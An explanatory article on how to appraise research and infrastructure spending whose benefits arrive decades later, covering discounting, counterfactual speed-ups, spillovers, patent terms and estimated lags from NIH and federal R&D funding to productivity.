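# How early investment in research and infrastructure pays off over long horizons

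## What it means for spending to pay off late

A long-horizon investment is one whose benefits arrive years or decades after its costs. Basic research is the textbook case. Other examples are a railway line that reaches a town before the town has grown, and an order for a new kind of battery while it still costs far more than the old kind. All of these lose money in their early years, and so do projects that will never pay off. The funder, whether a ministry, a company or a charity, has to decide whether the work is worth paying for before it is clear which projects will succeed.

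Judging projects by their early results rules out those that pay off late along with those that never do. *Why basic scientific research matters* (Weibel and Szabo, 2026), a World Economic Forum article, describes basic research as under growing pressure because money is tight and funders judge it by short-term impact. The alternative is an appraisal, in which an analyst lists a project's expected costs and benefits, dates each one, and calculates whether the benefits still exceed the costs after both are discounted for delay.

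### Three kinds of early investment

Research produces knowledge, which pays off mostly by making later inventions cheaper. *The Economics of Invention* (1959), a survey by the economist Richard Nelson, explains how. An inventor with little theory has to try one thing after another, as Charles Goodyear did with rubber and Thomas Edison did with the light bulb. The chemists who developed the contact method of making sulfuric acid had good theory, so they could work out on paper how most of the alternatives would perform, and they ran far fewer trials. Such theory pays off only when somebody uses it to invent something, which can take a long time and may happen in an industry that the original researcher never thought about.

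Early purchases can make a technology cheaper because producers learn by producing. Nelson cites studies from the 1950s in which the unit cost of a new product fell as experience accumulated, quickly at first and then more slowly. Analysts describe this pattern with a learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. At a learning rate of 20 percent, if the thousandth unit costs 100 dollars, the two-thousandth costs 80 and the four-thousandth 64. The buyer of the thousandth unit overpaid if only that unit counts, but if the order helped bring the price down, the payoff also includes what later buyers saved.

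Infrastructure pays off late because a road or a power line costs most at the start, takes years to build, and then serves people for decades, sometimes with few users until demand catches up. Unlike knowledge, it wears out and gets congested. Each lorry on a bridge leaves less room for others, whereas many engineers can use the same equation at once. In *Estimating the economic and budgetary effects of research investments*, Gullo, Page and colleagues (2024) observe that many US federal agencies model research like any other investment, including physical capital, and argue that the resulting projections may miss the actual effects of research.

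### One project, several answers

Suppose a project costs 100 dollars now and returns 15 dollars a year, after inflation, from year 10 through year 30. The 21 payments total 315 dollars. The lag, or the time between spending money and the benefit it causes, is ten years for the first payment and thirty for the last.

A funder cannot simply set 315 against 100, because a dollar in year 30 is worth less than a dollar today. One reason is that today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime. Another is that people expect to be richer later, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a later benefit counts for less than an earlier one, and the present value of a future cost or benefit is what it is worth today, after discounting. Prest (2020), in *Discounting 101*, gives the standard formula:

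PV = FV / (1 + r)^t

Here FV is the future amount, r the discount rate and t the number of years until it arrives. At 5 percent, the 15 dollars due in year 10 has a present value of 9.21 dollars, and the 15 dollars due in year 30 has a present value of 3.47 dollars.

The analyst must also choose a horizon, the number of years over which costs and benefits count. The table gives the present value of the project's benefits for three horizons and four discount rates. The project is worth its 100-dollar cost wherever that value is above 100 dollars.

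| Discount rate | 10-year horizon | 20-year horizon | 30-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 165 | 315 |
| 3% | 11 | 106 | 177 |
| 5% | 9 | 80 | 124 |
| 7% | 8 | 61 | 88 |

Dividing any of these figures by 100 gives the benefit-cost ratio, the present value of benefits divided by the present value of costs. Over 30 years, the ratio is 1.77 at 3 percent and 0.88 at 7 percent, so at 7 percent the funder should keep the money. Benefits over the full 30 years equal costs at a yearly rate of about 6.3 percent. Economists often quote this break-even rate as a project's return.

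The project is the same in every cell. At 5 percent it fails over 20 years and passes over 30. At 7 percent it fails over both, but only because the payments start late. If the same 21 payments began in year 1, their present value would be 163 dollars, and the project would pass.

The longer a benefit takes to arrive, the more its present value depends on the discount rate. In Prest's example, a benefit of 1,000 dollars that arrives in 200 years has a present value of 2.71 dollars at 3 percent and 39 cents at 4 percent, so a one-dollar investment to secure it passes a cost-benefit test only at the lower rate. Disagreement over which rate to use is partly about ethics and partly about which market returns to base it on.

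Governments tend to set horizons by rule. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, sets 60 years for infrastructure, 30 for refurbishing existing buildings, and 10 as the standard for most other proposals. The example project would fail under the ten-year standard at any discount rate, because only one payment of 15 dollars would count. If the horizon is shorter than the lag, none of a project's benefits count, however good the project is. Under the guidance, when a research project may have large benefits even after year 60, officials agree a suitable period with the Treasury.

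But a long horizon also makes the estimate less certain. In the example, at a 3 percent discount rate, 71 of the 177 dollars of benefit come from payments in years 21 to 30, which an analyst today knows least about.

### How a project can lose money for its payer and still be worth doing

The example leaves out who receives the 15 dollars. The private return is the gain to whoever paid, and the social return is the gain to everyone, including the payer. The difference between them is spillovers, the benefits that go to people who did not pay.

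Suppose the payer collects 5 of every 15 dollars and the rest goes to competitors who copy the idea and customers who get a better product for the same price. At 3 percent over 30 years, the payer spends 100 dollars and gets back 59, while everyone else gets 118. The payer loses 41 dollars and society as a whole gains 77. A firm that considers only its own return will appraise it correctly and turn the project down.

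Anyone counting benefits to "everyone" has to define who that includes, and the choice matters most for knowledge, which crosses borders easily. Officials who follow the UK government's guidance count only benefits to UK residents, except in special cases such as foreign aid. If a British laboratory's work helps farmers in Kenya, the officials would leave out most of that benefit.

Late payoffs create a second gap between private and social returns, even when the payer captures all the benefits while legal protection lasts. A US patent runs for 20 years from filing, and in many industries firms file at discovery, before the first sale. *Do fixed patent terms distort innovation?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) points out that an invention that reaches the market at once therefore gets the full term, one that takes ten years to develop gets half, and one that takes twenty gets nothing. In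 the example, a firm that files in year 0 and collects all the revenue up to year 20 receives 80 dollars in present value at 5 percent, which is a loss, while society's benefits run to year 30 and come to 124 dollars. The paper uses cancer research as its test case because trials of drugs for prevention or early-stage disease run longer than trials for late-stage patients and so use up more of the patent.

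*Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, a later version of the work by the same three economists, pairs the fixed patent term with another possible cause, short-termism, which is investors' unwillingness to wait. An investor who must have the money back after ten years collects only one payment of 15 dollars from the example project, but could then sell it. At a 5 percent discount rate, the twenty remaining payments would be worth about 187 dollars to a buyer in year 10, more than enough to make the original investment a good one. Impatience discourages long-term investment when buyers cannot tell a project that is about to pay from one that never will, and an unfinished research programme is very hard to judge from outside.

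Governments can in principle take a longer view than firms, but Gerard (2026), introducing a lecture in *Matt Clancy on Science and the Returns to R&D*, doubts that they always will. Voters are unlikely to reward politicians within a reasonable time for funding basic research, so politicians are tempted to fund development work that produces quick wins, even though that work draws on earlier basic research.

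### Nelson and Arrow on why firms underinvest in research

Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) helped give the case for public research funding its modern form. Albuquerque (2008), in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a reprint in a Brazilian journal, traces its argument to externalities, or spillovers. Nobody can predict what basic research will find, and much of its value goes to people outside the firm that did the work. Nelson also argued that a firm can be right not to pursue an invention it is sure would sell, if the missing science would cost more than the invention would earn. He added that the long lag before any commercial value appears makes the problem worse for a firm that has to survive in the short run.

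Kenneth Arrow, also at RAND, reached the same conclusion by analyzing the nature of information. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons to expect private firms to do too little research.

Nobody can fully insure against the risk that research fails, because a firm insured against failure has less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many projects, but this helps only partly.

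The researcher can also keep only a fraction of the value. Arrow imagines a long series of tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who then uses the metal for that purpose benefits from the tests. So does a second inventor who gets the idea of testing chemically related metals, and so do that inventor's customers. No patent system could let the researcher collect from all of them. Selling the information directly is also hard, because buyers cannot know what it is worth before they see it, and after they see it they have no need to pay.

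Arrow calls his remaining reason increasing returns in use. A discovery costs the same to make whether one person uses it or a million do. Once it exists, the efficient price is therefore just the cost of passing it on, but no firm would pay to make a discovery it had to sell at that price. A patent gets the discovery made but keeps some people from using it.

All three problems are worse for basic research, because its results are useful mainly in other people's research. Arrow concluded that a government, or another body not run for profit, would have to pay for part of it.

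This is a strong argument about direction, but it gives no amount and does not show that any particular project deserves money. Arrow thought a funder could probably do no better than estimate future returns from past ones, and he expected even that to be difficult.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of his 1959 paper but thought that "market failure" did not fully explain public research, because it justifies universities by what firms do badly and leaves out what universities do well. He also thought that he and Arrow had understated uncertainty by writing as if people could attach probabilities to outcomes, when in many cases nobody had imagined the path that events took. He had also wrongly assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent the findings of basic research, and by 2006 people were patenting many of them. Patents raise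 the private return to such research but let the holder shut other researchers out, which Nelson considered a bad trade-off.

A government that accepts the argument still has to decide how much to spend, and on what. In the lecture that Gerard introduces, Matt Clancy lists what it would need to know: the return on public research, the return on other uses of the same tax money, the harm that the tax itself does to the economy, and what the next dollar would earn as opposed to the average one. For a single project that pays late, the appraisal goes in this order:

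1. Work out what would happen without the money.
2. Estimate the lag before benefits arrive.
3. Estimate how large the benefits are, for the payer and for everyone.
4. Choose a horizon and a discount rate, and convert everything to present value.
5. Ask whether it would be better to wait and decide with more information.
6. Settle in advance what would justify stopping.

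## Comparing the investment with what would have happened anyway

An investment deserves credit only for the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Sometimes it creates a benefit that nobody would otherwise have produced. Often, especially in research, somebody else would have produced the same benefit a few years later, so the investment only makes it arrive sooner. The number of years gained is called the speed-up.

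### What a speed-up is worth

Suppose a discovery will be worth B dollars a year to society, indefinitely. The benefit would start in year T without the investment, and D years sooner, in year T − D, with it. The algebra is simplest if a dollar in year t has a present value of exp(−rt), where r is the discount rate and exp is the exponential function. This gives almost the same answer as dividing by (1 + r)^t. At a 3 percent discount rate, a dollar due in year 20 is worth 54.9 cents by the exponential method and 55.4 cents by division.

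A permanent benefit of B a year is worth B / r on the day it starts, and that sum then has to be discounted back to today:

With the investment: B × exp(−r(T − D)) / r

Without it: B × exp(−rT) / r

Subtracting gives the value of the speed-up:

B × exp(−rT) × (exp(rD) − 1) / r

When D is short, (exp(rD) − 1) / r is close to D, so the speed-up is worth about D extra years of discounted benefit.

Suppose a discovery worth 100 million dollars a year would arrive in year 20 without a grant, which is roughly when basic research has its greatest effect according to Gerard. A grant brings it forward to year 18. At a 3 percent discount rate, the two extra years of benefits are worth 100 × exp(−0.6) × (exp(0.06) − 1) / 0.03, or about 113 million dollars today. An analyst who credits the grant with the whole discovery gets about 1,940 million, roughly 17 times too much. If the grant cost 500 million,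 the analyst would calculate a benefit-cost ratio of almost 4, when the correct ratio is 0.23.

The size of the error depends only on the discount rate and how many years sooner the grant brings the discovery, not on how valuable or how far off the discovery is. The table keeps the discovery in year 18 and varies when it would have come without the grant.

| Without the grant, the discovery comes | Value of the grant (million dollars) | Share of the full value |
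|---|---|---|
| 2 years later | 113 | 6% |
| 5 years later | 271 | 14% |
| 10 years later | 503 | 26% |
| 20 years later | 876 | 45% |
| 50 years later | 1,509 | 78% |
| Never | 1,942 | 100% |

The formula assumes that the benefit never ends, but it also holds if something better replaces the discovery on a fixed date, because the grant still adds two years at the start. The formula fails if the discovery stays in use for a fixed period, whenever it appears. A drug that doctors use for 30 years, for example, gains two years of use at the start and loses two at the end. The speed-up is then worth 67 million dollars, entirely because earlier benefits are discounted less.

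Spending that only speeds up a discovery can also have a higher private return than social return, the reverse of the usual pattern. If two firms are racing for the same patent and extra spending lets one win by two years, the winner may collect the revenue for the whole life of the patent, while society gains only two years of earlier access.

### When an investment deserves full credit

Full credit is right when the investment could not be made later, as when a seed bank collects the last sample of a crop variety before it dies out. It is also nearly right when the wait would have been very long, as the 50-year row shows.

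In most cases the analyst doesn't know which situation applies, and even a small chance that nobody else would have made the discovery can greatly change the estimate. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that someone else would have made it two years later and a 10 percent chance that nobody ever would. The grant is then worth 0.9 × 113 + 0.1 × 1,942, or about 296 million dollars, and roughly two-thirds of that comes from the 10 percent chance. So an appraiser should put at least as much work into estimating the probability that the benefit would never have come as into the length of the delay.

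### How often someone else would have got there

The main evidence that discoveries would have come anyway is that different people often make the same one independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed such cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922). Robert Merton, who took up the argument in 1961, thought that discoveries come when accumulated knowledge has made them possible, whoever is working on them. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that Merton had 264 cases and that the largest collection since, which Dean Simonton compiled over a decade of manual searching, has 1,434.

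Different researchers sometimes make the same discovery at nearly the same time. Alonzo Church reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof in 1936, a year before Alan Turing's version appeared. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed a double helix for DNA in 1953, the same year as James Watson and Francis Crick's paper. A funder who backed Watson and Crick would probably have sped up the discovery only a little.

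But a list of repeated discoveries can't show what share of all discoveries are inevitable, because it leaves out the ones that only one person made and the ones that nobody made. Merton's own model illustrates this. He used the Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. If the average possible discovery has one successful discoverer, two or more people make 26 percent of the possible discoveries, one person makes 37 percent, and nobody makes the remaining 37 percent in the period. A list of repeated discoveries can also understate inevitability, because researchers who read that a rival has succeeded usually stop, and their nearly finished work is never counted.

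Li and colleagues tried to replace hand-made lists with citation data. Their index is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on, which suggests that the paper has displaced that work. They took 12,564 heavily cited papers with high scores and treated those that had displaced the same earlier work as versions of one breakthrough. The counts did not fit Merton's Poisson model because a few breakthroughs had many versions and most had few. The same pattern appeared in Merton's list, Simonton's list and a database of protein structures. Li and colleagues still agree with Merton that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions.

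Their measure can overcount simultaneous discoveries, though, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), readers checked 80 papers that an algorithm had picked out. Only 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries, and another 30 were cases in which the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. Even hand-picked cases are open to dispute. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) includes a doubt about whether the several discoverers of the conservation of energy, one of the most famous cases, all discovered the same thing.

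The comparison also depends on how much of the research system the counterfactual removes. Rival teams usually draw on the same journals, instruments and trained people, many of them publicly funded. If a funder withdraws from one team, the other may finish within months, but if every funder withdraws from the field, both teams disappear. Li and colleagues accept that funding affects how and when breakthroughs happen, though their evidence gives little indication of how long the delay would be. Multiple discovery is a good reason to assume that one more grant in a crowded field brings a discovery forward only slightly, but a weak reason to assume the same of a whole research budget or a subject that nobody else is studying.

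### Arriving sooner or going somewhere else

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, applies the same distinction to humanity's whole future. He imagines a curve of how well humanity is doing at each moment, so the area under it is the total value of the future. An "advancement" shifts the curve to the left, so everything happens a little earlier. This is a speed-up in the sense used above, though Ord uses "speed-up" for a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Other changes permanently change the curve's height. A "gain" raises it by a fixed amount in every later year, and an "enhancement" raises it by a fixed percentage.

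If humanity's end comes on a fixed date, an advancement of δt years is worth approximately

(v_end − v_now) × δt

where v_now and v_end are the value of a year today and of a year at the end. In effect, humanity skips a year at today's level and gets an extra one at the final level. If a year is worth 1 unit now and 5 at the end, moving all progress forward by a year adds 4 units, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a million. A 1 percent enhancement, with an average year worth 3 units, adds 30 units over a thousand years and 30,000 over a million. If progress also brings the end forward by a year, for example because it leads to a technology that destroys civilisation, the advancement loses value.

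Ord thinks most candidates for a permanent improvement turn out to be advancements, since somebody else would usually have made the discovery later. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so inventing it in any one of them mostly affected when it began. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so its inventors may have changed more than the timing. Historians still argue about whether the industrial revolution would have happened if it had not started where it did. *On the value of advancing progress* (Ord, 2024) suggests that people who want to improve the long-run future might favour some kinds of progress over others, "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there."

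Ord does not discount wellbeing for being later, and his conclusions depend on that. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a million-year future is worth almost no more than a thousand-year one. Even then, a permanent change is worth many times as much as a two-year speed-up, so the distinction between them still matters.

Speeding up science can bring forward harms as well as benefits. On Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours Podcast* page, Matt Clancy imagines reforms that make science run 10 percent faster for ten years, which leaves the world about a year ahead. If a cheap way to engineer viruses was due in ten years, it also arrives a year early. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) weighs the benefits against the harms by comparing the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. He assumes that a year of science eventually raises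 everyone's income by 0.25 percent in every later year. If incomes grow by 1 percent a year, that is the same as reaching each level of income three months sooner.

Clancy starts with a parent who could delay both the benefits and the dangerous technology by a year. Going ahead exposes the child to one more dangerous year, in which the child dies with probability d. A child who dies never has a child of their own, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. In return, the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing rises by about 0.125 percent through income and 0.261 percent through health. The gains and losses balance when 2d equals 0.386 percent, or d is about 0.2 percent. In a fuller model, the break-even point is 0.12 percent. The forecasts Clancy considers most credible imply an added risk of 0.002 to 0.04 percent a year, which favours going ahead. He is much less sure once he includes the chance that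 such a technology ends civilisation, because the two groups of forecasters he relies on differ by a factor of about 140 on that risk.

### Whether the money displaces other money

Even a new project may not involve new spending. A city that was about to repair a bridge may accept a national grant for the work and spend its own money elsewhere. Economists call this crowding out, or displacement. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public money leads others to spend more, perhaps because a new finding makes a company's own research more promising.

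Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in the US Congressional Budget Office working paper *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, estimate that an extra federal dollar for nondefense research leads companies and state and local governments to spend 25 cents more of their own money on research. For infrastructure, they restate the office's 2021 estimate that an extra federal dollar raises total spending by only 85 cents, because state and local governments cut their own by 15 cents.

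The 25 cents comes mainly from data that economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens assembled on unexpected changes in federal research appropriations. Those changes differ in size and timing from the policy the budget office wanted to model, an extra 30 billion dollars a year for ten years. Campbell and colleagues therefore used the data to re-estimate how other research spending responds in each year after a change in appropriations, then added up the responses over ten years. They also required the response to keep the same sign throughout and otherwise set it to zero.

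Other studies give stronger evidence that public research spending draws in private money than they do about how much. A review of studies from before 2000 called the evidence ambivalent, but later studies have mostly found crowding in. A 1999 study found that an extra $1 million of federal spending on basic research raised private spending by about $700,000, but Campbell and colleagues could not convert that into a ten-year figure. For biomedical research, a 2023 study found a peak response of 0.7, compared with 0.2 in Fieldhouse and Mertens's work. The 25-cent figure is also an average over the whole nondefense research budget, so a particular grant may draw in much more or displace money that a foundation was about to give.

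Both figures change the costs in an appraisal as well as the benefits. If the federal government spends 100 million dollars on roads, total road spending rises by 85 million. At 1.50 dollars of benefits per dollar of new road, the benefits are 127.5 million instead of 150 million, though the states also have 15 million left over that is worth something to their residents. If the 100 million goes to research instead, it draws in another 25 million. At a return of 3 dollars per research dollar, the benefits are 375 million, or 3.75 per federal dollar. The benefit-cost ratio is still 3, because society has spent 125 million.

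An analyst can also count the return on private research drawn in by federal funding twice. Fieldhouse and Mertens measure the effect of federal research on productivity across the whole economy, which already includes any gains from that private research. So when Campbell and colleagues use that estimate, they do not add a separate return for the 25 cents.

### A National Institutes of Health 40 percent smaller

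It is harder to estimate what would have happened under a different overall budget. In a 2025 *Science* paper, Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat tried to work out how a 40 percent smaller budget for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US federal funder of nondefense research, would have affected later drugs. The Trump administration had proposed a cut of nearly that size.

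The NIH ranks grant applications by peer-review score, so researchers can guess which ones a smaller budget would have excluded. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that four economists took the grants made to outside researchers from 1980 to 2007 and marked the 40 percent with the worst scores as "at risk". They then looked for links between those grants and the patents on 557 drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. All were small-molecule drugs, which patients often take as pills.

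Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the counts:

| Link between a drug's patents and NIH research | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges NIH funding | 40 | 7% |
| A patent acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |
| A patent cites a paper from NIH-funded research | 331 | 59% |
| A patent cites a paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |

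The drugs linked to at-risk research include the leukaemia treatment Gleevec and, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may thwart new medicines*, Gilead's Emtriva and Truvada.

None of these rows shows how many drugs would not exist without the funding. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* quotes the economists' warning that a citation does not prove a drug "could never have been developed in its absence". An inventor may cite a paper as background or because it describes a standard method. If the NIH had rejected the grant, a charity, a company or another government might have paid for the same work, or the applicant might have won a grant the following year. Another laboratory might also have published the result a little later. The quarter-of-citations test, which reduces the count from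 286 to 65, removes some incidental links but does not show whether the work would have been funded or the result found anyway.

The method also leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and other biological drugs, as well as devices, surgical techniques and grants made after 2007. It follows only direct citations, so it doesn't count a discovery that led to a drug through another discovery. Good Science Project gives the example of Francisco Mojica's research in 1992, which led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR and eventually to a treatment for sickle cell disease whose patents do not cite him. The method also doesn't count the later work of scientists whom a smaller NIH would not have trained.

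The result of the speed-up formula depends heavily on the missing figure for the delay. If every drug is equally valuable and its benefits last indefinitely, then at a 3 percent discount rate, delaying all 65 of the closely linked drugs by five years is equivalent to losing nine of them for good. Delaying all 286 by one year is equivalent to losing about eight. If one in ten of the 65 would never have appeared and the rest would have come five years late, the loss is equivalent to about 15 drugs.

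## Estimating how long research takes to pay off

The examples so far assumed a date for each discovery. For real research, an appraiser has to estimate the date, and the lag between funding and payoff is long because several delays follow one another. A legislature approves the money, and an agency spends it over several years. Researchers do the work and publish a paper. Somebody builds on the paper and applies for a patent, and a company turns the invention into a product. The research raises productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, only as customers gradually adopt the product.

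Most studies measure only part of this sequence, and they start measuring at different points. The same research can therefore have a lag of nine years in one calculation and more than twenty in another.

### From approval to spending

Campbell and colleagues used US budget records to measure the delay between approval and spending. For each research account, they calculated the share of a year's appropriation (the sum Congress approves) that the agency spent in that year and in each later year. On average, agencies spend about three-quarters of the money in the first two years and take up to seven years to spend all of it.

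The average covers programmes that spend their money at very different speeds. NASA spends nearly 60 percent of the money for its deep space exploration systems in the year Congress approves it, and nearly all of it within three years after that. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly funds university science, spends less than 20 percent of its basic research money in the year of approval and takes about seven years to finish. The NSF is probably slower partly because grants pay out over their whole term.

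Delays between approval and spending push back the costs as well as the benefits. If Congress approved an extra 30 billion dollars a year from 2027 to 2036, agencies would spend only 266 billion of the 300 billion by the end of 2036. At a 3 percent discount rate, 100 dollars that an agency spends three years after approval has a present value of 92 dollars. An appraiser who dates that cost at approval overstates its present value by about 9 percent.

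### From a grant to a paper to a patent

Citations give the best evidence on the middle of the sequence, because patents have to cite the earlier work they build on. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) describes how Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked nearly 5 million US patents to 32 million scientific papers. They gave a paper a distance of 1 if a patent cites it directly, 2 if a patent cites a paper that cites it, and so on.

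Of the papers with at least one citation, 80 percent connect to a later patent, either directly or through a chain of citations, and 61 percent of patents connect back to a paper. When a patent cites a paper directly, the patent application comes about six years after the paper, on average. Indirect links typically take up to 20 years. Patents rarely cite mathematics papers directly, but many connect to them through other papers.

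The 80 percent figure leaves out papers that nobody cited. A long chain of citations can also connect a paper to a patent that drew very little on it. The six-year average is more useful, but it covers only papers that a patent cited, and it starts at publication, so it omits the time the funder waited for the research to be done.

*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) traces 365,380 NIH grants, nearly all that the agency made from 1980 to 2007, forward to patents. Its sample therefore includes grants that led to nothing. The later study of a 40 percent smaller NIH, which all three also worked on, began with approved drugs and looked backwards.

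| Link between a grant and a patent | Any life-science patent | Patent on an approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| The patent acknowledges the grant | 8.4% of grants | under 1% |
| A private-sector patent cites a paper from the grant | 31% of grants | 5% |

Most of the links between grants and patents run through papers that other people used, so an appraiser who waits for grant holders to file their own patents will miss them. About two-thirds of grants in the data had no link to a patent, either directly or through a paper.

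The economists also tested whether basic research takes longer to pay off. Because "basic" has no agreed definition, they compared grants in several ways, including whether the proposal named a disease, whether it concerned humans and whether the NIH had asked for research on that subject. Private-sector patents cited papers from 35 percent of the grants that named a disease and 30 percent of those that did not. The rates were nearly identical for research on humans and other research. Even research on simple organisms such as viruses and bacteria that did not target a disease did almost as well as research on more complex animals.

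Biomedical grants that named no disease seem to take longer than disease-targeted grants to produce patents on approved drugs, but they also go on producing them for longer. A funder who compared the two groups too early would underrate the research with no disease target. Still, calling a biomedical grant "basic" is a weak reason to assume a much longer wait for a patent. This may not hold in fields such as mathematics, where the links to patents are mostly indirect.

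### From research spending to productivity

Campbell and colleagues estimate that the effect of federal research on productivity grows at an accelerating pace for 15 years after the money is spent, then tapers off and declines over the next 15. The Congressional Budget Office had previously used the same time path for research as for infrastructure.

With this profile, the measured benefit depends heavily on the time horizon. If the effect rose and fell in straight lines, 22 percent of the total would arrive in the first ten years and half after year 15. Because the estimated rise accelerates, the share in the first ten years is even lower, so a ten-year horizon would leave out more than 78 percent of the benefit.

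The profile draws on three studies of the US economy, chiefly *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023). Fieldhouse and Mertens read budget documents, committee reports, presidential statements and newspapers to find out why Congress made 257 large changes to the research budgets of five agencies. They excluded the 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as stimulus spending in a recession, because the recession itself might affect later productivity. They then estimated the effects of the remaining changes over the following 15 years.

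After an increase in nondefense research funding, events come in roughly the order that one would expect if the research caused the gain:

| What increases | Years after Congress approves the money |
|---|---|
| Government research spending | little change for a year and a half, peak at about 6 |
| Number of researchers | 3 to 8 |
| New technology books | 3 to 8 |
| Patents, weighted by their value to investors | 7 to 13 |
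| New science and engineering doctorates | from 7 or 8, peak at about 10 |
| Business productivity | clearly higher from 8 to 15 |

Spending peaks much later here than in the budget records, probably because Congress often follows one increase with another. The timing also depends on the agency. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left out NASA, whose budget changes are among the largest in their data, productivity rose somewhat sooner, but the estimates were less precise.

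Some of the late gain may not come directly from research. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that state and local governments gradually build more schools, roads and utilities after federal research funding rises, and these may raise productivity too. They found no lasting gain from defense research within 15 years. Secrecy may prevent most spillovers, or they may take longer than 15 years.

Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, applied a different method to 125 years of US data. They looked for jumps in public research spending that the earlier path of the economy did not predict, such as those for the Manhattan Project and the moon landing. The effects on output and productivity were largest near the end of their 15-year window. Their data include defense research, so the result fits poorly with the finding that defense research has no lasting effect.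 Lags this long are also hard to estimate precisely, because 125 years contain only eight separate 15-year periods. Antolin-Diaz and Surico warn against using their estimates to decide whether an effect is permanent or just very long-lasting.

Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, used patents rather than budgets, comparing government-funded patents with private ones and dating each by when the inventor applied. An unexpected rise in government-funded but privately owned patents had its largest effect on productivity eight to nine years later.

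### How the three studies were put on one clock

Campbell and colleagues counted all three sets of results from the date when Congress approves the money, as Fieldhouse and Mertens already did. They shifted Antolin-Diaz and Surico's results by three years to allow for the delay before agencies spend the money. Three years is on the long side, since agencies spend three-quarters of the money within two years.

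They shifted an earlier version of the patent results by eight years, allowing three for the money to be spent and five between spending and a patent application. Most of the productivity effect then falls about 15 years after the change in funding, close to the other studies' estimates.

That agreement depends heavily on the five-year figure, which Campbell and colleagues took from Li, Azoulay and Sampat. Gazzani and colleagues cite the same paper, along with another, but calculate returns assuming that 15 years pass between research spending and a patent. They also try 10 and 20 years. Li, Azoulay and Sampat's paper can support either reading because it gives a curve showing the share of grants linked to a patent at each age, rather than one typical lag.

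If the lag is five years, productivity peaks about 16 or 17 years after Congress approves the money. If it is 15 years, productivity peaks after about 26. The extra ten years reduce the present value of the benefit by about a quarter at a 3 percent discount rate and by half at 7 percent. Five years looks short for patents that build on somebody else's paper, since Ahmadpoor and Jones found an average of six years between the paper and the patent alone. It may be about right for patents that grant holders file themselves.

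Fieldhouse and Mertens do not need any assumption about patents, so their study is the better evidence that productivity starts to rise within 15 years. It is weaker evidence of when the rise ends. Their effect and Antolin-Diaz and Surico's are both still large in the last year estimated, so the published results cannot show whether the peak comes later. Fieldhouse and Mertens gave the budget office an unpublished extension to 20 years in which the effect declines after year 15, but it covers only five of the 15 years of decline in the office's profile.

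In "Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth" (1990), the economist James Adams found a lag of roughly 20 years between the publication of academic research and its effect on productivity in the industries that use it. The six years from paper to patent and the eight or nine from patent to peak productivity add up to only about 15. Adams's figure is longer, perhaps because it also reflects knowledge that reached industry indirectly.

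### The slower route through people

Research funding also helps train people, whose work pays off on a different schedule, and Campbell and colleagues modelled this separately. In their model, a newly hired researcher starts contributing to patents quickly, and those patents take about five years to affect productivity. A new doctorate has no benefit until the student graduates, but the benefit then lasts for the student's career, which they assume is 25 years.

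The model based on researchers and their training gives a different answer from the profile that rises for 15 years and falls for 15. If research received an extra 30 billion dollars a year from 2027 to 2036, productivity gains would still be growing in 2056 under this model, but would peak in 2047 and then shrink under the model based on a stock of research knowledge. The budget office gives the two models equal weight. An appraiser who is unsure which to use should at least try both, especially for a programme that mostly pays for students.

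### How fast knowledge loses its value

The benefits of research begin after a lag, and how long they last depends on knowledge depreciation. This is the yearly rate at which past research becomes less useful, usually because something better replaces it.

Economists generally use a depreciation rate of 16 percent a year for research, the standard rate of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts. Researchers at the bureau have also estimated that aerospace research loses 7 percent of its value a year, health and energy research 9 percent, and other nondefense research 16 percent. The average, weighted by federal spending, is 9.5 percent.

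All of these rates measure private loss, or how quickly research stops adding to its owner's profits. Suppose a company develops a drug and a rival then uses the same biology to make a better one. The first company's research may now earn it almost nothing, but the knowledge still produces benefits through the rival's drug. The rate for society should therefore be lower. The economist Zvi Griliches made this point in 1979 and added that it was hard to see where evidence on that rate would come from. Campbell and colleagues know of no research on the question since.

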